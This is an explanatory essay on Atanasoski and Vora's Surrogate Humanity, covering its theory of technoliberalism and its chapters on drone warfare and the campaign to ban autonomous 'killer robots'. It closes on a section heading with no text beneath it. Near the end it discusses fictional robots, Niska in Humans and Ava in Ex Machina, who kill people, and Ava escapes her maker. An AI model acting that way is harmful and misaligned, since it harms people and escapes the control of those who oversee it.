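# Atanasoski and Vora on drones, killer robots and the idea of the human in war

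## The book and the ideas behind its chapters on war

Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora (2019), in *Surrogate Humanity*, study the robots, artificial intelligence and other machines that engineers and investors expect to take over human work. The book belongs to feminist and critical race studies of technology, whose scholars examine how ideas about gender and race influence the way machines are made and used. Most of it is about civilian life, including factory automation, errand apps and robots that display emotion. The last two of its six chapters are about war. Chapter 5 covers military drones and the claim that they are "unmanned". Chapter 6 covers "killer robots", the campaigners' name for weapons that would pick out and attack targets by themselves, and the campaign to ban them. Both chapters apply a general theory set out earlier in the book, and their conclusions about war are hard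 to follow without it.

Atanasoski trained in literature and cultural studies and was teaching at the University of California, Santa Cruz, when the book came out. She now chairs the department of women, gender and sexuality studies at the University of Maryland, according to the university's *Neda Atanasoski* page. The profile *Kalindi Vora* at CST, a research centre in Bonn, describes Vora as a cultural theorist and anthropologist. Vora has moved from the University of California, Davis, to Yale. Atanasoski's interest in weapons goes back to her first book, *Humanitarian Violence* (2013), on wars that the United States justified in humanitarian terms. In The Good Robot's podcast episode *Rethinking Creepy Technology with Nassim Parvin and Neda Atanasoski* (2025), she said her work on technology grew out of asking, during that research, how drones could pass for humanitarian weapons in NATO's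 bombing of Serbia and Kosovo in 1999.

### Technoliberalism

Atanasoski and Vora define technoliberalism as "the ideology that technology advances human freedom and postracial futurity", a phrase the literary scholar J. D. Schnepf (2021) quotes in *Disenchanting Technoliberalism*, a review of their book. In their definition, adherents foresee a world without labour, in which people have left behind racial and all other social differences. "Liberal" here refers to the older tradition of thought whose model human being, the liberal subject, is a free and rational individual who governs himself. It has little to do with the left wing of American politics.

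Atanasoski and Vora consider the belief false, and useful to those who profit from the present order. In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, an article on robots in film and engineering, they call technoliberalism the "political alibi" of racial capitalism, meaning an economy that profits from ranking people by race and paying those ranked low little or nothing for their work. The alibi is that machines will make everyone equal in the future, so nobody needs to look closely at who does the work now.

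One of their examples is Jeremy Rifkin's *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014), which forecasts that cheap, networked technology will release hundreds of millions of people from paid work. Atanasoski and Vora examined it in a 2015 article, also titled *Surrogate Humanity*, from which they later developed several chapters of the book. Rifkin described a Philips electronics factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms matched the output of the company's Chinese plant with a tenth of the workers. He saw this as a step towards general emancipation. Atanasoski and Vora noticed that the robots replaced workers in China, who appear in the story only as a function that a machine can now perform more cheaply, while the people whom automation frees to be creative live mostly elsewhere. Rifkin did expect poorer regions to gain as well, through workshops equipped with 3D printers, but to Atanasoski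 and Vora this looked like creativity trickling down from rich cities to everyone else.

The critique of technoliberalism extends beyond biased software. In Mackereth's interview *Neda Atanasoski on AI, Racial Capitalism and Labour*, Atanasoski discussed facial recognition, which is less accurate on Black and brown faces. Better training data could correct that bias, but the improved system would then identify Black and brown people more reliably, and she doubted that this was desirable given how police have used surveillance against them. She prefers to ask which relations between people a technology makes easier or harder, and finds it unproductive to class technologies as good or bad in themselves.

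### The surrogate human effect

The theory's other main term, the surrogate human effect, describes how enthusiasm for machines combines with the liberal picture of a free person. The idea starts from slavery, and in a short essay in *BAR Book Forum*, Atanasoski and Vora call the effect a "racial grammar", something like a set of rules that people follow without stating them.

Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of American slavery, published *Scenes of Subjection* in 1997. In law an enslaved person was a commodity, and Hartman argued that an owner could treat this human property as an empty vessel for his own feelings, wishes and values. In a sentence quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, she wrote that "the dispossessed body of the enslaved is the surrogate for the master's body". A master could act and make his will felt through a body that was not his own. The free man lived from the labour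 of the enslaved and also knew himself to be free by comparison with them. In a passage that Glick places at the head of an essay on Hartman in *Progress notes*, she describes the slave as "the object or the ground" that makes the bourgeois subject possible, and against which liberty and citizenship take their meaning.

Atanasoski and Vora adopt this structure and trace it forward in time. Servants, colonised people, wives and industrial service workers have all held the supporting position, and designers now assign it to machines. The comparison is about the position and does not depend on robots suffering. Atanasoski stressed to Mackereth that technology is "decidedly not human". In their *BAR Book Forum* essay, Atanasoski and Vora add that the wish for such machines descends from the wish for fully controllable labour, with the added attraction that machines, unlike enslaved people, pose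 no threat of rebellion.

For Atanasoski and Vora, a surrogate helps to make a person what he is. Schnepf points out that this differs from the everyday meaning, a substitute who steps in for a person and leaves him unchanged. Their theory rests on the claim that "the liberal subject is an effect of the surrogate relation". They hold that the self-governing individual came into being by having others in an unfree supporting role, rather than existing first and then acquiring helpers. A creditor is roughly comparable, since a man may exist before he lends money but becomes a creditor only when somebody owes him something. Who counts as fully human therefore shifts over time, and Atanasoski and Vora call the human "a moving target".

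That claim goes further than the historical evidence. Historians have amply documented that slaveholders owed their leisure to forced labour, but it does not follow that nobody can conceive of a self-governing person without an unfree one in the background. A defender of liberalism could reply that abolitionists turned the ideal of self-government against slavery itself. The 2015 article contains material for an answer. In it, Atanasoski and Vora draw on the historian Lisa Lowe, who argued that empires used emancipation, free wage labour (including indentured labour) and free trade to go on ruling. If Lowe is right, the end of slavery moved the line between free and unfree work without removing it. Even so, this shows only that liberal freedom has repeatedly come with somebody else's unfreedom, and history alone cannot settle whether it must.

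### A civilian example

Atanasoski and Vora's analysis of Alfred, an errand service that won the technology site TechCrunch's start-up competition in 2014, shows the whole pattern at small scale. For $99 a month, a subscriber got a personal helper who bought groceries, collected dry cleaning and had the home cleaned. On signing up, the subscriber saw one worker's photograph and background check. That worker then came for the house keys, although the subscriber could avoid the meeting by sending the company a picture of the keys to copy. Some tasks went to workers from other services, Handy for cleaning and TaskRabbit for errands. The subscriber did not have to be at home for any of this or remember anyone's name, since every worker went by "Alfred". One founder said of the app that "the services in your life know you and they are automatic".

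People did all the cleaning, and the company's innovation was to arrange it so that the customer never met them. Atanasoski and Vora compare these workers to "enchanted objects", the designer David Rose's term for smart devices that seem to anticipate what their owner needs. The subscriber comes home to finished chores and can enjoy the free time as personal independence because the workers have left no trace. Atanasoski and Vora quote a reporter, Sarah Kessler, who worried about unfair labour practices but tried the service anyway, because coming home to completed errands "sounds amazing". They describe this kind of hidden labour in the book as "propping up the apparent autonomy of the liberal subject", in a passage they quote again in *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*.

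For Atanasoski and Vora, the arrangement is racial because the service inherited a category of work, domestic and supposedly degrading, that white American households long assigned to women of colour, together with an idea of happiness that depends on not seeing that work done. They do not say that every Alfred was Black, Asian or Latina, and they suppose that the customers were a diverse group. This makes their claim more subtle but also harder to check, since a survey of the workers' backgrounds could count against a cruder version of the theory but not against theirs.

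Amazon's Mechanical Turk brings the pattern closer to artificial intelligence. It is an online marketplace where employers post small tasks, such as sorting images into categories, for people around the world who earn a set price for each. Amazon's slogan for it was "artificial artificial intelligence", because the buyer receives what looks like the output of fast software but is produced by people. Atanasoski and Vora warn against stopping once the hidden workers have been found. They also ask why it is so attractive for the helper to disappear, and they carry that question into their chapters on war.

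### What sort of evidence this is

Atanasoski and Vora interpret sources such as company websites, advertising, engineering projects, futurist books, films and art. In their acknowledgments they also mention an archive of Cold War sources on robotics, automation and race, and interviews at the robotics museum and the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With this material they can show what designers and advertisers present as desirable and which assumptions recur across products. A company's slogan is good evidence of what the company thought customers wanted, but poor evidence of how its workers fared or what most customers felt.

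Atanasoski and Vora do not measure what weapons do either. Other kinds of research would have to establish whether drones kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft, or whether an automatic targeting system makes more mistakes than a soldier, and the theory could be right whatever the answers. To dispute it, a critic has to show that the authors misread a text or picked unusual examples, or that a simpler explanation fits equally well. For instance, thrift and convenience might account for much of Alfred's appeal.

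Reviews have mostly been warm. Schnepf found the range of objects "staggering", from a Westinghouse "mechanical servant" to Amazon's Alexa and military drones, and saw a sign of the theory's explanatory power in the way each object confirmed and refined it. But a theory that every case confirms may have been framed so that no case could count against it, and it would gain from an example of a machine that creates no surrogate relation. Atanasoski and Vora do look for something like that. Kang (2022), in a review subtitled *Resistant art practices under technoliberalism*, presents the book as a search for other models of human-machine interaction. One of their examples is Kelly Dobson's art project Machine Therapy, whose machines make demands of their users instead of soothing and obeying them as a servant would. Chad A. B. Wilson, in the *Journal of American Culture*, thought these glimpses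 of resistance were the part that "needs further exploration". That remark is the closest to a complaint among the extracts on the publisher's page, where one would expect mainly praise.

Participants raised sharper questions at a seminar with Vora in February 2021, according to the University of Cambridge's *Surrogate Humanity* (2021) page. Sarah Dillon, who helped to lead it, asked how Atanasoski and Vora place machines in relation to enslaved people, what this kind of critique can achieve, and whether such a racial grammar applies worldwide. Jenny Carla Moran raised a possible problem with analysing an object through the idea of the Other, which scholars developed to understand how societies exclude people. Dillon's question about whether the racial grammar applies worldwide is fair, because the theory draws so much on slavery in the Americas. In a later article with Rana Jaleel, which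 the University of Maryland summarises, Atanasoski addresses a related problem, arguing that accounts of racial capitalism should include other slave systems, such as the Ottoman one.

### Terms for weapons and control

Discussions of military machines often confuse whether a machine has a crew on board with whether a person decides when it fires. A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but people on the ground fly it and a person decides when it fires. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person activates it. It need not be an aircraft or uncrewed. A crewed warship, for example, can carry a defensive gun that finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself.

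Military writers describe the human role by its relation to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack.

These phrases describe a person's place in the procedure but don't specify how much influence that person has. An operator who has a few seconds to confirm a computer's suggestion, with no independent view of the target, is in the loop but may decide very little. Many campaigners and governments therefore speak of *meaningful human control*, a proposed requirement that people keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force.

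## How the authors read "unmanned" drone warfare

In chapter 5, Atanasoski and Vora object to what the word "unmanned" suggests about the war as a whole. The word accurately describes the aircraft, since the Predator, an armed drone that the United States flew in its wars after 2001, has no crew on board. Schnepf's review quotes a key sentence from the chapter, and readers can reconstruct the reasoning behind it from the review.

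"Unmanned" means only that the attacker's body is absent. Pilots, video analysts and mechanics still do the work, many of them far from the fighting. Atanasoski and Vora argue that an armed drone also depends on there being people on the ground whom its owners are willing to kill, and that race helps to mark those people out. With its own soldiers out of danger, the attacking state can present its war as innocent.

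In a sentence from page 137 that Schnepf quotes, Atanasoski and Vora conclude that a new, technoliberal form of empire "proclaims its innocence through the twin conceptions of human autonomy and the unmanned". The two ideas probably complement each other, even though one puts people in charge of the war and the other leaves them out of it. "Human autonomy" implies that the attacking side uses free and rational judgment, while "unmanned" means that its soldiers are away from the place where people die. A government that relies on both ideas can take credit for careful decisions and still seem absent from the violence.

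American officials did talk this way. In *Drone*, a critical paper for the Transnational Institute, Graham (2016) quotes the White House spokesman Jay Carney, who in January 2012 called US counterterrorism operations "exceptionally precise, exceptionally surgical and exceptionally targeted". Graham also quotes an Air Force officer who said that armed drones appealed to politicians partly because using them might involve no American casualties.

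Atanasoski and Vora call drones "cobots", short for "collaborative robots", an engineers' term for machines built to work next to people, for instance on a factory line. Schnepf explains the term through a drone's targets rather than, as one would expect, its pilots and analysts, writing that drones are cobots "insofar as they depend on the racialized dynamics of killable human targets". On this account, both the person who fires a missile and the person it kills are part of the system.

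That is a strange use of "collaborator", but the surrogate human effect helps explain it. Hartman's enslaved person filled two roles at once, which drone warfare seems to divide between a machine and human beings. The aircraft acts for the attacker at a distance, and the people below it provide the contrast that makes the attacker look free. This reading is an inference from Schnepf's short summary, but it would explain why Atanasoski and Vora do more than point out the hidden crew.

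### The people behind one patrol

Keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, according to an Air Force figure in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). The larger Global Hawk surveillance drone needed 300, and an F-16 fighter fewer than 100 per mission. The F-16 figure is only loosely comparable, because a fighter's mission normally lasts hours and the drone figures cover a whole day. General Philip Breedlove, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, told the newspaper that the service's biggest staffing problem was "manning our unmanned platforms".

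Writers have since applied the number to things other than a day's flying. An infographic that Graham reprints gives "as many as 168 people" for a single strike or surveillance operation. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) breaks down a 24-hour patrol by role, and its figures add up to 212 people for four aircraft. These include 77 maintenance staff, 39 leaders, a video crew of 30, 12 people in signals intelligence and only 14 pilots, about one in fifteen of the total. This distribution matters more to Atanasoski and Vora's case than the exact total, because most of the labour is in jobs that the public does not associate with flying or fighting.

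The Air Force has openly acknowledged these people, though. Clausen, a public affairs airman, opens *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, an article on an official Air Force website, by denying that the aircraft "fly themselves as autonomous super machines". Clausen then describes the weather forecasters, intelligence staff and others from more than 30 Air Force career fields who support each patrol. The service prefers the term "remotely piloted aircraft", which mentions the pilot. If "unmanned" conceals labour, it does so mainly in public talk about drones. The Air Force has sometimes drawn attention to that labour because it wants recognition for its personnel.

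One strike shows how both the crew and the targets figured in the decision to attack. In February 2010 a Predator followed three vehicles that were approaching American soldiers in central Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed the events from military documents. In Florida, an employee of the contractor SAIC led a team of analysts who watched the live video, and she typed their observations into a chat system for the pilot in Nevada. She reported "military aged males" with "possible weapons", although the video did not show what the men were carrying. She also reported children, but later changed the word to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked between 7 and 13 years old. The pilot passed the information to the Army unit on the ground. An Army captain with whom she had no direct contact ordered an airstrike, which killed at least 15 Afghans in a convoy of innocent men,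 women and children.

Atanasoski and Vora's theory suggests that the drone's crew in Nevada might not have read the same unclear shapes as fighters if they had thought of the people in the convoy as more like themselves. The newspaper's account fits this explanation, since being male and of a certain age counted towards suspicion and a seven-year-old could be taken for an adolescent. It also fits a simpler explanation, that fear for American troops might have produced the same mistake without any racial judgment. The convoy was heading towards those troops, and the crew already believed that the vehicles carried insurgents.

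The case also complicates the link between "unmanned" and innocence. So many people took part that the analyst could say it was not her job to second-guess commanders. A system involving many people can weaken each person's sense of responsibility as much as one that is apparently unmanned. In *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing*, Asaro studies this side of drone warfare, treating pilots, analysts and commanders as workers in a bureaucracy that both watches and kills.

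### Empty land and unmanned "spacetime"

The full title of chapter 5 is "Machine Autonomy and the Unmanned Spacetime of Technoliberal Warfare". Schnepf gives the title without explaining "spacetime". The best clue to its meaning is a passage about Mars in *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, where Atanasoski and Vora connect the absence of people with innocence and refer readers to the book for what they call "technoliberal empire".

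Atanasoski and Vora discuss a 2014 newspaper article whose author proposed sending self-copying robots to make Mars habitable. The robots might cut ice on Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, and ferry it to Mars for water. The idea of such machines goes back to a design the mathematician John von Neumann sketched in 1949. His "universal constructor" would carry its instructions on a tape, collect parts, build a duplicate of itself and give it a copy of the tape, so that every later machine would follow the original instructions. Atanasoski and Vora argue that the instructions on Mars would be to make land productive for its owners, and that the robots would reproduce a colonial relation to land as they copied themselves.

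No human would set foot on Mars until the robots had finished, which makes the plan look harmless. Atanasoski and Vora accept that nobody has ever lived there and that a colony would subject no one to foreign rule. But they argue that settlers on Earth told a similar story about "human-free" and uncultivated land, and treated it as free for the taking even where people lived on it.

"Unmanned spacetime" probably means a place and an imagined future without the people who would complicate the picture. In the skies over Afghanistan, the attackers are missing, and the people on the ground appear mainly as shapes to assess. This is an inference from the article and the chapter title, but it would explain why the authors chose a word that covers more than an aircraft. The parallel with Mars is limited, since robots there would have no victims.

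Katherine Chandler's *Unmanning* (2020), a history of drones from the 1930s onward, contains a case that comes closer. The United States used drones in its nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The authorities had to move the inhabitants, who lost their home and suffered lasting effects on their health. In a passage quoted in Hall's *Book review* (2021), Chandler writes that the American idea of machine-like global control was "only made conceptually possible by erasing the land below".

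### Chandler and Chamayou

Chandler also explains better than Atanasoski and Vora how the idea of an aircraft without people took hold. Chandler's *A Drone Manifesto* examines the Firebee, a jet-powered drone that Ryan Aeronautical designed in 1948 and that gunners and pilots used for target practice. In 1953 Ryan's magazine introduced it to the public as "The Bee with an Electronic Brain", which flashed across the sky in response to "ghostlike controls that may be miles away". An operator on the ground controlled the aircraft by radio with a control stick, while pre-set programs helped to keep it steady. The magazine mentioned the people on the ground but attributed the action to the machine.

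Chandler sees the same habit in a 2015 newspaper headline saying that a "drone" had killed the Islamic State hacker Junaid Hussain. The headline did not mention the pilots, image analysts, lawyers and commanders involved. For Chandler, a drone is better understood as a cyborg, a joining of human and machine, whose users deny the connection. In *Unmanning* she calls this denial a "disavowal" and argues that it helped make targeted killing possible.

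Atanasoski and Vora published their chapter a year before *Unmanning*, and the two works agree on much, including the importance of colonial violence. Atanasoski and Vora also explain why the denial appeals to people. If liberal culture prizes an individual who depends on nobody, a weapon that seems to need nobody fits that ideal, much as the errand service Alfred did for its customers. The Firebee raises a difficulty for this explanation. Its makers made it look independent when it was a practice target and had no enemy population beneath it. The illusion of a machine acting alone can evidently arise without racialised targets, so Atanasoski and Vora need another reason to think the two are connected in modern drone warfare.

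The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou is closer to their point about innocence. In *A Theory of the Drone*, which Schnepf quotes, he sets out the reasoning by which a weapon becomes "humanitarian". Humanitarians aim to save lives, the drone saves "our" lives, and so the drone is a humanitarian technology. The argument works only if one overlooks the word "our". Chamayou also considers it new that armed drones make it "impossible to die as one kills" (quoted by Graham). He objects that governments now protect their soldiers to a degree that upsets the traditional arrangement, in which soldiers faced danger to protect civilians.

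Graham's figures show how many people the word "our" leaves out. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that American drones killed between 2,499 and 4,001 people in Pakistan from 2004 to May 2016, including between 424 and 966 civilians. A claim to save lives therefore depends on whose lives the speaker counts, although these estimates do not show whether other weapons would have killed more people.

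Chamayou's criticism could apply to any state that protects its own soldiers by endangering other people. Atanasoski and Vora ask why some lives came to count as "ours" and others did not, and they find the answer in the history of race and empire. They also think this division helps define the people whose lives count as "ours" as fully human. Graham offers some support for the racial part of their argument. He describes a study of about 1,600 comments on YouTube videos of drone strikes, in which most viewers wrote as if the view from above made them superior to the people they saw. Because the study concerns spectators, it offers little evidence about how crews choose targets. In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) examines how the United States used metadata and geolocation algorithms to choose targets for killing, and places the practice in a longer history of often racialised violence.

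### Drone Selfies

Atanasoski and Vora also look for other ways to imagine these machines. Their example is "Drone Selfies", a 2014 set of photographs by IOCOSE, a group of Italian artists. The pictures show drones photographing themselves in mirrors. HuffPost's *Imagine A World Where Drones Are So Bored They're Taking Selfies* identifies one of the settings as a bathroom. The photographs belong to a series called "In Times of Peace", about what drones might do once war has ended. IOCOSE's announcement, *In Times of Peace* (2014), describes an earlier part of the series, in which a drone spent a month attempting the same 100-metre race while a Nike running app recorded its times.

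The joke depends on the drones being useless. In a statement reproduced by DroneLife (2014), the artists ask, "What would a drone do if terror were over?" and grant that drones do not have lives. In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, Atanasoski and Vora value how the imagined drones turn their surveillance equipment on themselves in "non-productive vanity", so that they no longer watch other people or work for their owners.

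Yet the photographs also leave out every human being. A drone alone before a mirror seems to fly itself, which is the illusion Atanasoski and Vora attack in chapter 5. The people whom real drones watched are missing too. Graham describes another artwork of 2014, #NotABugSplat, for which French, American and Pakistani artists laid an enormous portrait of a girl across a field in north-western Pakistan, so that anyone looking down from a drone would see a child's face. According to a Pakistani human rights group, a drone strike in 2009 had killed her parents and brother. Because the portrait makes a drone's target visible, it suits Atanasoski and Vora's argument better in that respect than the example they chose.

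### Where the argument holds

The claim that people remain at work inside automated warfare has held up well as armies have adopted artificial intelligence. King (2025), in *AI, Automation, and War*, argues that AI will not replace human commanders and combatants. He interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli armed forces and technology industries, according to Jacobin's review of the book, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). King found that armed forces mostly used AI to support decisions, for example in planning and targeting, and that technology companies had moved closer to military work as a result.

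King agrees with Atanasoski and Vora about the crew, but he is also sceptical of "human-machine teaming", the idea that weapons and people act as equal partners. He might well object to "cobot" for the same reason. Atanasoski and Vora could answer that the machines they describe are never equal partners, since a surrogate is by definition subordinate. King's interviews cannot settle the rest of their argument, because insiders can describe how an organisation works but are unreliable on how it looks to the people it targets.

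Much may have changed even if people still approve each strike, because they approve many more strikes than before. Alnajar, reviewing King, sees an unresolved tension in King's evidence from Gaza, where the Israeli system Gospel produced far more targets than the earlier 50 to 100 a year.

Chapter 5 is harder to apply to Ukraine. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have flown enormous numbers of drones. Many crews work close enough to the front for the enemy to reach them, and each side hunts the other's operators. Atanasoski and Vora's point about hidden labour still applies, since these drones need pilots, technicians and workshops. But Chamayou's point about invulnerability does not hold there, because an operator can die while killing. Ukraine also does not need "unmanned" weapons in order to appear innocent, because it can say that it is defending itself against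 an invasion.

Race also fits the war in Ukraine less well. Operators there often see the soldier they are about to kill on video, and they kill him because he is an enemy soldier. Russia's war can reasonably be called imperial, and Russian leaders arguably treat Ukrainians as a lesser people, but neither point explains why Ukrainian operators find Russians killable. The chapter is more convincing as an account of one kind of war, in which a powerful state strikes people who cannot strike back, than as an account of drones in general. The phrase "technoliberal warfare" in its title suggests that Atanasoski and Vora may have intended only the narrower account. Israel's drone strikes in Gaza, which Graham discusses alongside the American ones, also fit that account.

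Counting the target as part of the drone system explains little in general, because every weapon needs a target. It explains more when the attacker has to decide who counts as an enemy. In Ukraine, a uniform or a position in a trench usually identifies an enemy. Over Afghanistan in 2010, analysts had to interpret blurred figures and could fall back on their assumptions about Afghan men. If Atanasoski and Vora are right, crews should misread unclear evidence as a threat more often when they regard the people below as racially different, even when the danger to their own troops is the same. Researchers could test this by showing analysts matched footage with different descriptions of where it was filmed. Without such evidence, the claim that drones depend on racialised targets is a plausible interpretation of American drone warfare, but it is much less secure than the claim that drones depend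 on their crews.

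## The campaign against killer robots and the human it defends

In chapter 6, Atanasoski and Vora move from drones, which people fly, to weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. The chapter is as much about the opponents of these weapons as about the weapons, and its argument depends on how those opponents describe the difference between a machine and a person.

### The case for a ban

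In November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked governments, in a 50-page report called *Losing Humanity*, to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone could deploy them. Human Rights Watch calls *Losing Humanity* the first major civil society report on the subject in a 2014 sequel, *Shaking the Foundations*.

*Losing Humanity* starts with the law, which requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians. When fighters wear no uniform, soldiers often have to judge what someone intends. The report gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could identify with her fear and see that the children are playing, while a machine might detect one person running towards it and two others carrying weapons.

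The report also treats compassion as a check on killing that works alongside the law. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, even under orders. A machine would have no such reluctance, so a ruler could use it to fire on his own people without worrying that his troops might change sides. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that a machine would also feel no rage or panic. Human Rights Watch knew that soldiers commit atrocities, but it considered the restraint that emotion sometimes provides too valuable to lose.

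Its other main argument is about accountability. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, a court would struggle to convict a commander who had not picked the target or a programmer who could not have foreseen the attack, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The law deters crimes partly because somebody can go to prison for them.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, began in April 2013. Human Rights Watch (2013) argued at the launch that governments had to act before investment and new military doctrine made killer robots impossible to stop. A month later Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria on the weapons. By November the members of a treaty on conventional weapons had agreed to discuss them.

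Peter Asaro, the philosopher who described drone crews as workers in a bureaucracy, has since made a more purely moral case. He spoke in May 2025 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that co-founded the campaign. In his *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), he said new law should rest on "our common shared humanity" and on human dignity. Asaro would let regulated machines under human supervision target things that are military by nature, such as army vehicles, but not people or civilian objects that an army might be using.

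Asaro begins with proportionality, the rule that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. To apply it, somebody must weigh a life or a town's water supply against the value of a target. Asaro holds that these values are not numbers, so a programmer who assigns them numbers does so arbitrarily, and an engineer who lets an algorithm learn them from data gives up responsibility for them. Only a moral agent with lived experience can understand what a death means. He concludes that a life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily". Better accuracy would not help, because a weapon could hit exactly the intended person and the killing would still lack a moral judgment.

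Asaro also distinguishes attacking a tank, while accepting that its crew may die, from attacking a person directly. The purpose of force in war is to remove a threat, and he argues that a machine built to hit people makes their destruction a goal in itself. This step is less convincing, because a human sniper also aims at a person. If the sniper's real purpose is to end a threat, the commander who switches on a machine may have the same purpose. Asaro could answer that the sniper can reconsider before firing, whereas the machine's designers have, in his word, "pre-authorized" the killing. That answer relies on his point about judgment, as does most of his argument.

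### How fear of the machine defines the human

According to Schnepf, Chapter 6, "Killer Robots: Feeling Human in the Field of War", describes how fear of these machines has "naturalized the liberal subject as the exemplary human". Naturalising an idea means making something with a history look like a fact of nature. Schnepf's summary is brief, but Atanasoski and Vora's wider theory suggests how they argue this.

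Campaigners describe the killer robot mainly by what it lacks. It has no compassion, it cannot make moral judgments and no court can punish it. The reverse of this list describes a human who feels for others, judges independently and answers for his choices. This human is close to the liberal subject, with tender feelings added. Because the machine is frightening, readers side with this human and have little reason to ask where the description came from or how many people in war resemble it. In Hartman's account, slavery gave the free man a standard to measure his freedom against. One can infer from Schnepf's sentence and the surrogate human effect that the killer robot does something similar for the feeling soldier.

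Two consequences seem to follow, although Schnepf does not attribute either to the chapter. One is that killing by people can look better than it is. If a machine's attack is wrong because no person weighed it, an attack that a person did weigh may seem morally acceptable. Yet people weighed every stage of the 2010 airstrike on the Afghan convoy. The legal scholar Emily Jones makes a related complaint in a book discussed on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. She argues that humans and machines are "already working together to make life/death decisions", and that lawyers overlook this because they imagine the two as separate.

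The other consequence concerns who counts as human. The soldier in *Losing Humanity* spares the children because he recognises a mother's fear. The analyst who watched the convoy in 2010 also saw children, and she changed the word to "adolescents". She had all the human faculties the report values, but they did not protect the people on her screen. Atanasoski and Vora write more generally, in *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, that insisting on a legally recognised shared humanity "erases asymmetries within the category of human". Asaro's appeal to "our common shared humanity" is open to the same criticism, though he can reply that shared humanity is a standard and that he names slavery among the violations of it.

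Soldiers can also feel compassion for robots. In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, Hoijtink and Tröstl retell a 2007 Washington Post story about an American army test in the Arizona desert. A robot shaped like a stick insect was clearing mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time and crawling on. It was working as designed, but the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it "inhumane". Soldiers in Iraq held a funeral for another robot, with a 21-gun salute. Hoijtink and Tröstl contrast this tenderness with the emotional distance that remote warfare puts between soldiers and the local people who die in it. The colonel's feelings were presumably sincere, which is a problem for anyone who relies on compassion to protect civilians, because soldiers feel it for the people or things they have learned to care about.

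Campaigners can reasonably reply that a movement against one kind of weapon need not deal with every kind of killing. The treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines left rifles lawful without endorsing them. But opponents of landmines based their case on the farmers and children who lost limbs years after a war had ended, not on the humanity of riflemen. The campaign against killer robots compares the weapon with a human killer, and its arguments from compassion and dignity favour the human. That makes it more open to Atanasoski and Vora's criticism than other disarmament campaigns have been.

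### The drone operators' letter

Atanasoski and Vora do find something hopeful in the feelings of people who kill. In 2015 four former American drone operators published an open letter against the drone war. Hoijtink and Tröstl report that the operators condemned "an institutional culture callous to the death of children and other innocents" and described their own emotional distress and psychological disorders. Atanasoski and Vora see "the failure of bureaucratized killing" in the letter, and an opening for critique.

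A bureaucracy divides killing into small tasks, so each employee can treat the death as the result of a procedure, as the analyst in the 2010 case seems to have done. This arrangement stopped working for the four letter-writers, who had done their parts of the job but still felt responsible for the whole. This explanation goes beyond the phrase Hoijtink and Tröstl quote, but it fits the word "bureaucratized".

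The example appears to conflict with chapter 6, because Atanasoski and Vora value the feelings of drone operators but distrust the idea that feeling makes a soldier human. The difference probably lies in what the feelings are used to support. *Losing Humanity* treats compassion as a reason to keep people in charge of killing. The operators had been in charge, and they cited their distress as evidence against the institution that employed them. Their letter is awkward for both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons because it shows that human operators have consciences, but also that their consciences did not stop the strikes at the time.

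Four people cannot speak for a whole profession, however. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, in a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, warn that researchers have little data on drone operators' experiences. They examined first-hand testimonies and found that black-and-white accounts of the work often reinforce images that the testimonies contradict. Some operators may be proud of what they did, or upset for reasons such as exhausting shifts. Readers may also pity the operator and forget the dead. That would repeat the pattern that Atanasoski and Vora criticise, in which the suffering of distant people serves to show the depth of an American's conscience. Their reading of the letter avoids this only if the letter draws readers' attention back to the people under the drones.

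Hoijtink and Tröstl suggest that soldiers' affection for robots might make similar criticism possible, because a military that mourns a machine and ignores a dead civilian is hard to defend. That is plausible, but they also note that giving robots names and medals helps make war bearable for soldiers, and therefore easier to continue.

### Fictional killer robots and the limits of rights

Nobody doubted that the letter-writers were human, whereas fictional robots usually have to ask to be recognised as human. In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot* (2020), Atanasoski and Vora discuss Niska, a robot in the television series *Humans* who works in a brothel, becomes conscious and kills a customer. She later gives herself up for trial, but the authorities can try her only if she is a person, so they test whether she can feel pain, love or grief. Atanasoski and Vora object to the story's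 assumption that a being who proves it can feel must then receive rights, and that this settles the injustice. They contrast this outcome, in which one individual joins the existing order without changing it, with strikes, boycotts and revolutions, in which people act together to change the order. They find Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, more unsettling. She kills her maker, abandons the man who helped her to escape, and never asks for acceptance.

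The article is about fiction and does not mention the campaign for a ban. Its criticism is still relevant to appeals to dignity, since people who make them also want the law to recognise somebody's humanity. But it objects to treating rights as the *only* remedy. An enforceable right to life would greatly help a villager whom an army has wrongly put on a target list, even if it left the global distribution of power unchanged.

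### Whether opposition needs an ideal human

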